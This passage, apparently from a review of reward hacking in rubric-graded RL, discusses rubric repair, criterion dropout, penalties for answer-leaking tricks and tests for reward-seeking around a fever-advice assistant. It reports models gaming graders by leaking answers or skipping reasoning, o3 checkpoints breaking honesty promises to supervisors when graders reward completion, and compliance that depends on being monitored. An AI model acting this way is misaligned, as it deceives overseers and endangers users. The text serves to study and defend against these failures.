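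In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer passes. For the feverish baby, an attacker might recommend paracetamol before asking the baby's age. The repair could change the rubric item "asks the baby's age" to "asks the baby's age before giving any advice about medicine".

To test the rubrics, Yang and colleagues used pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and measured how often the rubric gave that answer the higher score. A tie counted as half. The averages over nine sets of pairs were:

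| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One prompt | 70.1% |
| Repairs based on descriptions of possible flaws | 71.7% |
| Repairs based on written answers without deliberate flaws | 72.8% |
| ChasingTail, the best earlier method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric therefore helped very little. Most of the gain depended on giving it an actual bad answer that the judge had passed. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

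The effect on trained models was smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 general questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge and GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, RubricArmor gave the best average for all three policies, but by only 0.6 to 1.5 points over the best alternative. Each run lasted about 47 updates (three passes through the data in batches of 128 questions). The earliest hacking in CHERRL began at step 68, so these runs were probably too short to show whether the repaired rubrics resist prolonged optimization.

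An accepted repair takes at least six model calls, and the loop can run for seven rounds. It stops after three consecutive rounds without a repair, which happened for more than half of the questions. The developer runs the loop once per rubric, before training. This would be a manageable amount of compute for an assistant with a single rulebook, where one repaired rubric might serve thousands of conversations.

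One model serves as the attacker, flaw checker, repairer and reviewer, so a clinical error that it can't detect will probably survive every round. The method also needs an adjustment for procedures. Its instructions for writing the first rubric are to check outcomes instead of prescribing a particular solution. That works for general questions, but a guideline also prescribes steps, which a rubric that checked only the final referral would miss.

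### Hiding criteria during training

Even a repaired rubric stays the same throughout training, which gives the policy plenty of time to learn what satisfies it cheaply. With Rubric Dropout, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, proposed in August 2026, the reward at each step ignores a random share of the criteria:

$$\text{Reward} = \frac{\text{weight of the remaining criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{weight of all the remaining criteria}}$$

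At least three criteria always remain. At any one step, the same criteria count for all rollouts of a prompt, because GRPO could not fairly compare rewards based on different criteria.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make a lead that rests on a single criterion unreliable. Suppose each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped at each step. A rollout that beats its group on only one criterion then loses its lead half of the time, while a rollout that beats its group on four loses its whole lead only one time in 16. But before GRPO's normalization, dropout scales every rollout's expected advantage by the same factor, so a shortcut is still rewarded on average. Yang and colleagues offer their argument for dropout as intuition and haven't shown that it explains their results.

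They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the policy on questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The scores in the table are Claude's, and the last column gives the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected.

| Subject | Dropout | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Credited by training judge only |
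|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping at the right time would have helped much more, because the best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout. Developers can use both measures, and dropout could give some protection if the stopping point is hard to identify.

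The method needs only one extra line in the reward code and no extra judge calls. Dropout rates from 30% to 50% worked best, while 60% did slightly worse than no dropout in medicine. With the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), 50% dropout brought no improvement in medicine. An alternative that gave more weight to the criteria on which rollouts differed most scored 27.0 in medicine, lower than the ordinary reward.

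Near-duplicate criteria weaken the protection from dropout. If a rubric contains both "asks the baby's age" and "establishes how old the baby is", 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole, so both disappear half the time. It improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

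Some exploits will survive either version of dropout. A very long answer can earn credit on many criteria at once, so it keeps most of its advantage whichever criteria are dropped. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. And it treats essential steps like any others, so with 50% of criteria dropped, the criterion for the baby's referral would count in only half of the updates. Exempting essential steps and prohibitions from dropout seems safer for a procedure, but the experiments didn't test this.

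### Penalties for known tricks

If a developer already knows how models cheat, the simplest response is to subtract points for it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions, where the model has to write its reasoning in a marked section and then give a letter. Models had learned to put the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or to write at length before the section began. The composite reward is

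$$R = R_{\text{ans}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{pre}}$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. A small embedding model computes $P_{\text{leak}}$ by comparing the reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the penalty equals the highest similarity if that exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{pre}}$ is a fixed penalty for too many words before the reasoning section. Neither penalty requires a language-model judge, so they add very little computation.

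The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 from the same exam and 200 from another set of health questions. The share of responses with one of the two tricks was:

| Model | Test questions | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then RL with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same exam | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Other set | 57% | 45% | 20% |
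| Llama-3.2-3B | Same exam | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Other set | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen. For Llama, they reduced reward hacking on familiar questions, but on the other set the hacking rate was higher than before training, and accuracy fell from 20% after SFT to 15%. Tarek and Beheshti attribute both results to the broader knowledge those questions require. That could explain the lower accuracy, but it less clearly explains why the model would skip its reasoning more often.

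These rates come from the same phrase matching and word count as the penalties, so a model could fill the reasoning section with a summary of the patient's symptoms, add the correct letter, and count as well behaved. The penalties may also be too small to discourage the known tricks. If the program accepts the format, a correct answer with a leak similarity of 0.8 still earns 0.6, more than the 0 for honest reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

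Fifteen people also compared responses, and the paper reports that they chose the penalized Llama model more than five times as often as the untrained one. With 150 judgments and four options, a preference that strong would give a chi-square statistic of at least 27, but the paper reports 13.4, so one of the figures must be wrong. Because the comparison was with the untrained model, SFT alone might account for the preference.

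Named penalties are still worth having for prohibitions that a program can check, such as the one on advising paracetamol for a baby under two months. They are a poor defence against a policy learning new ways to exploit the reward, because each penalty covers only behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

### Following the procedure or seeking approval

These countermeasures make particular exploits harder or less rewarding, but they don't show why a model behaves well when it does. An assistant might ask a baby's age because the guideline requires it, or because it expects a grader to check. Both motives produce the same behavior during training as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

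Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model is reward-seeking when it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. It is reward hacking when its actions earn a high reward in an unintended way. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it thinks a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

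Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers behaviour $f$ and another authority, such as users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour:

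$$\text{Gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the other authority's. The documents have to give the two authorities conflicting preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, since capable models tend to recognize this as a test. To validate the method, they trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority. In a set of short programming tasks, the gap correctly showed which authority each version had been trained to please.

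They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model promises its supervisor that it will be honest, but can finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
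| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The drop to 9% is the striking result, because the company's leadership supposedly preferred completion in that condition. The later checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. On neutral questions of programming style, siding with the grader also became more common during RL on average across 14 evaluations, though the trend varied between them. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards had a similar effect, raising its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

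These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differed in many ways, so one unsuccessful replication doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RL on checkable tasks need not produce reward-seeking.

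Researchers are beginning to develop a theory of when to expect reward hacking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework by van der Weij and colleagues for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. The intuition is that if 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, a habit rewarded in only one of them has 100 chances to be reinforced, while a strategy rewarded in all of them has 1,000.

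This matters for procedures because training under many rulebooks should teach a model to read the current one instead of memorizing an old one, but it could also teach the model to work out what the grader rewards. Both strategies generalize across rulebooks, and they lead to different behaviour only when the grader and the rulebook disagree, for example when a judge gives credit for a question the assistant never asked. If such cases are common in training, seeking approval earns more reward than following the rules.

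In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that a model's trained compliance with a policy can depend on whether the model is being monitored. A control model without the traits they had implanted largely did not show this pattern.

### An evaluation plan for a fever assistant

Suppose a developer is training an assistant to answer parents' messages under the NICE fever guideline, using simulated parents and a language model that grades the answers against a rubric. Each test case has a hidden file with the child's age, temperature and other signs. A program can compare the assistant's advice with the facts in this file, including those the assistant never asked about.

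| When | Test | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Edit good replies by deleting the age question or moving it after advice on medicine | A reward that ignores missing or misordered steps |
| Before training | Have a model write dangerous replies that meet every criterion | Gaps and loose wording in the rubric |
| During training | Score each checkpoint with judges from other model families | Exploitation of the training judge |
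| During training | Search early and late replies for phrases or habits that have spread | A trick that nobody predicted |
| After training | Change one fact, such as the age from six weeks to eight months | Giving standard advice whatever the guideline's conditions |
| After training | Use a new parent simulator that mentions danger signs only if asked | Skipping questions, or relying on one simulator's habits |
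| After training | Put a guideline with a different temperature threshold in the prompt | Reciting a memorized rule |
| After training | Have clinicians compare replies blind, without the rubric | Padding, false statements and other faults the rubric omits |
| After training | Fine-tune two copies on opposite claims about the grader | Reward-seeking |
| After training | Repeat cases with and without a notice that clinicians will review the conversation | Compliance that depends on monitoring |

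In the tests that change one fact, a pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. An assistant that refers every child will be right about the six-week-old in each pair but will fail every pair in which the older child has only green signs. The program can also use the hidden file to record a violation when the assistant recommends paracetamol for a six-week-old without first asking the child's age.

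Rare failures need many cases. If the assistant misses no danger signs in $n$ independent cases, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is about 3% for 100 cases and 1% for 300. A developer who wants to claim that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of red signs therefore needs to test it on at least 300 cases with a red sign and find no misses. Those cases should include a range of signs, since 300 variations on a high temperature would not test whether the assistant misses grunting.

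For the reward-seeking test, one copy could read documents in which the grader rewards short replies without questions and the clinic wants the assistant to ask the age. The other copy would read documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy skips the age question in 40% of conversations and the second in 5%, there is a 35-point shift towards what the grader rewards. Running the same test on the pre-RL model would show how much of that gap RL added. The test needs substantial resources and access to the model's weights, so it makes sense to run it only after the assistant has passed the others. The monitoring test needs few resources but is easier to fool, because a model that treats every test as monitored will behave the same with and without the notice. Reviewing a random sample of real conversations after release is a useful check on this.

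The developer should set the pass marks in advance and keep the final cases and at least one judge out of all decisions during training. Even choosing among dozens of checkpoints by one judge's scores mildly optimizes against that judge.

Developers can use the pattern of failures to decide what to repair. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the other judges' scores fall, the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint and use a better judge. If all the judges give high scores but clinicians prefer the untrained model's replies, the rubric is probably missing something or giving it too little weight. If the assistant does well on every test except the one with the altered threshold, it most likely needs training examples under several versions of the guideline.
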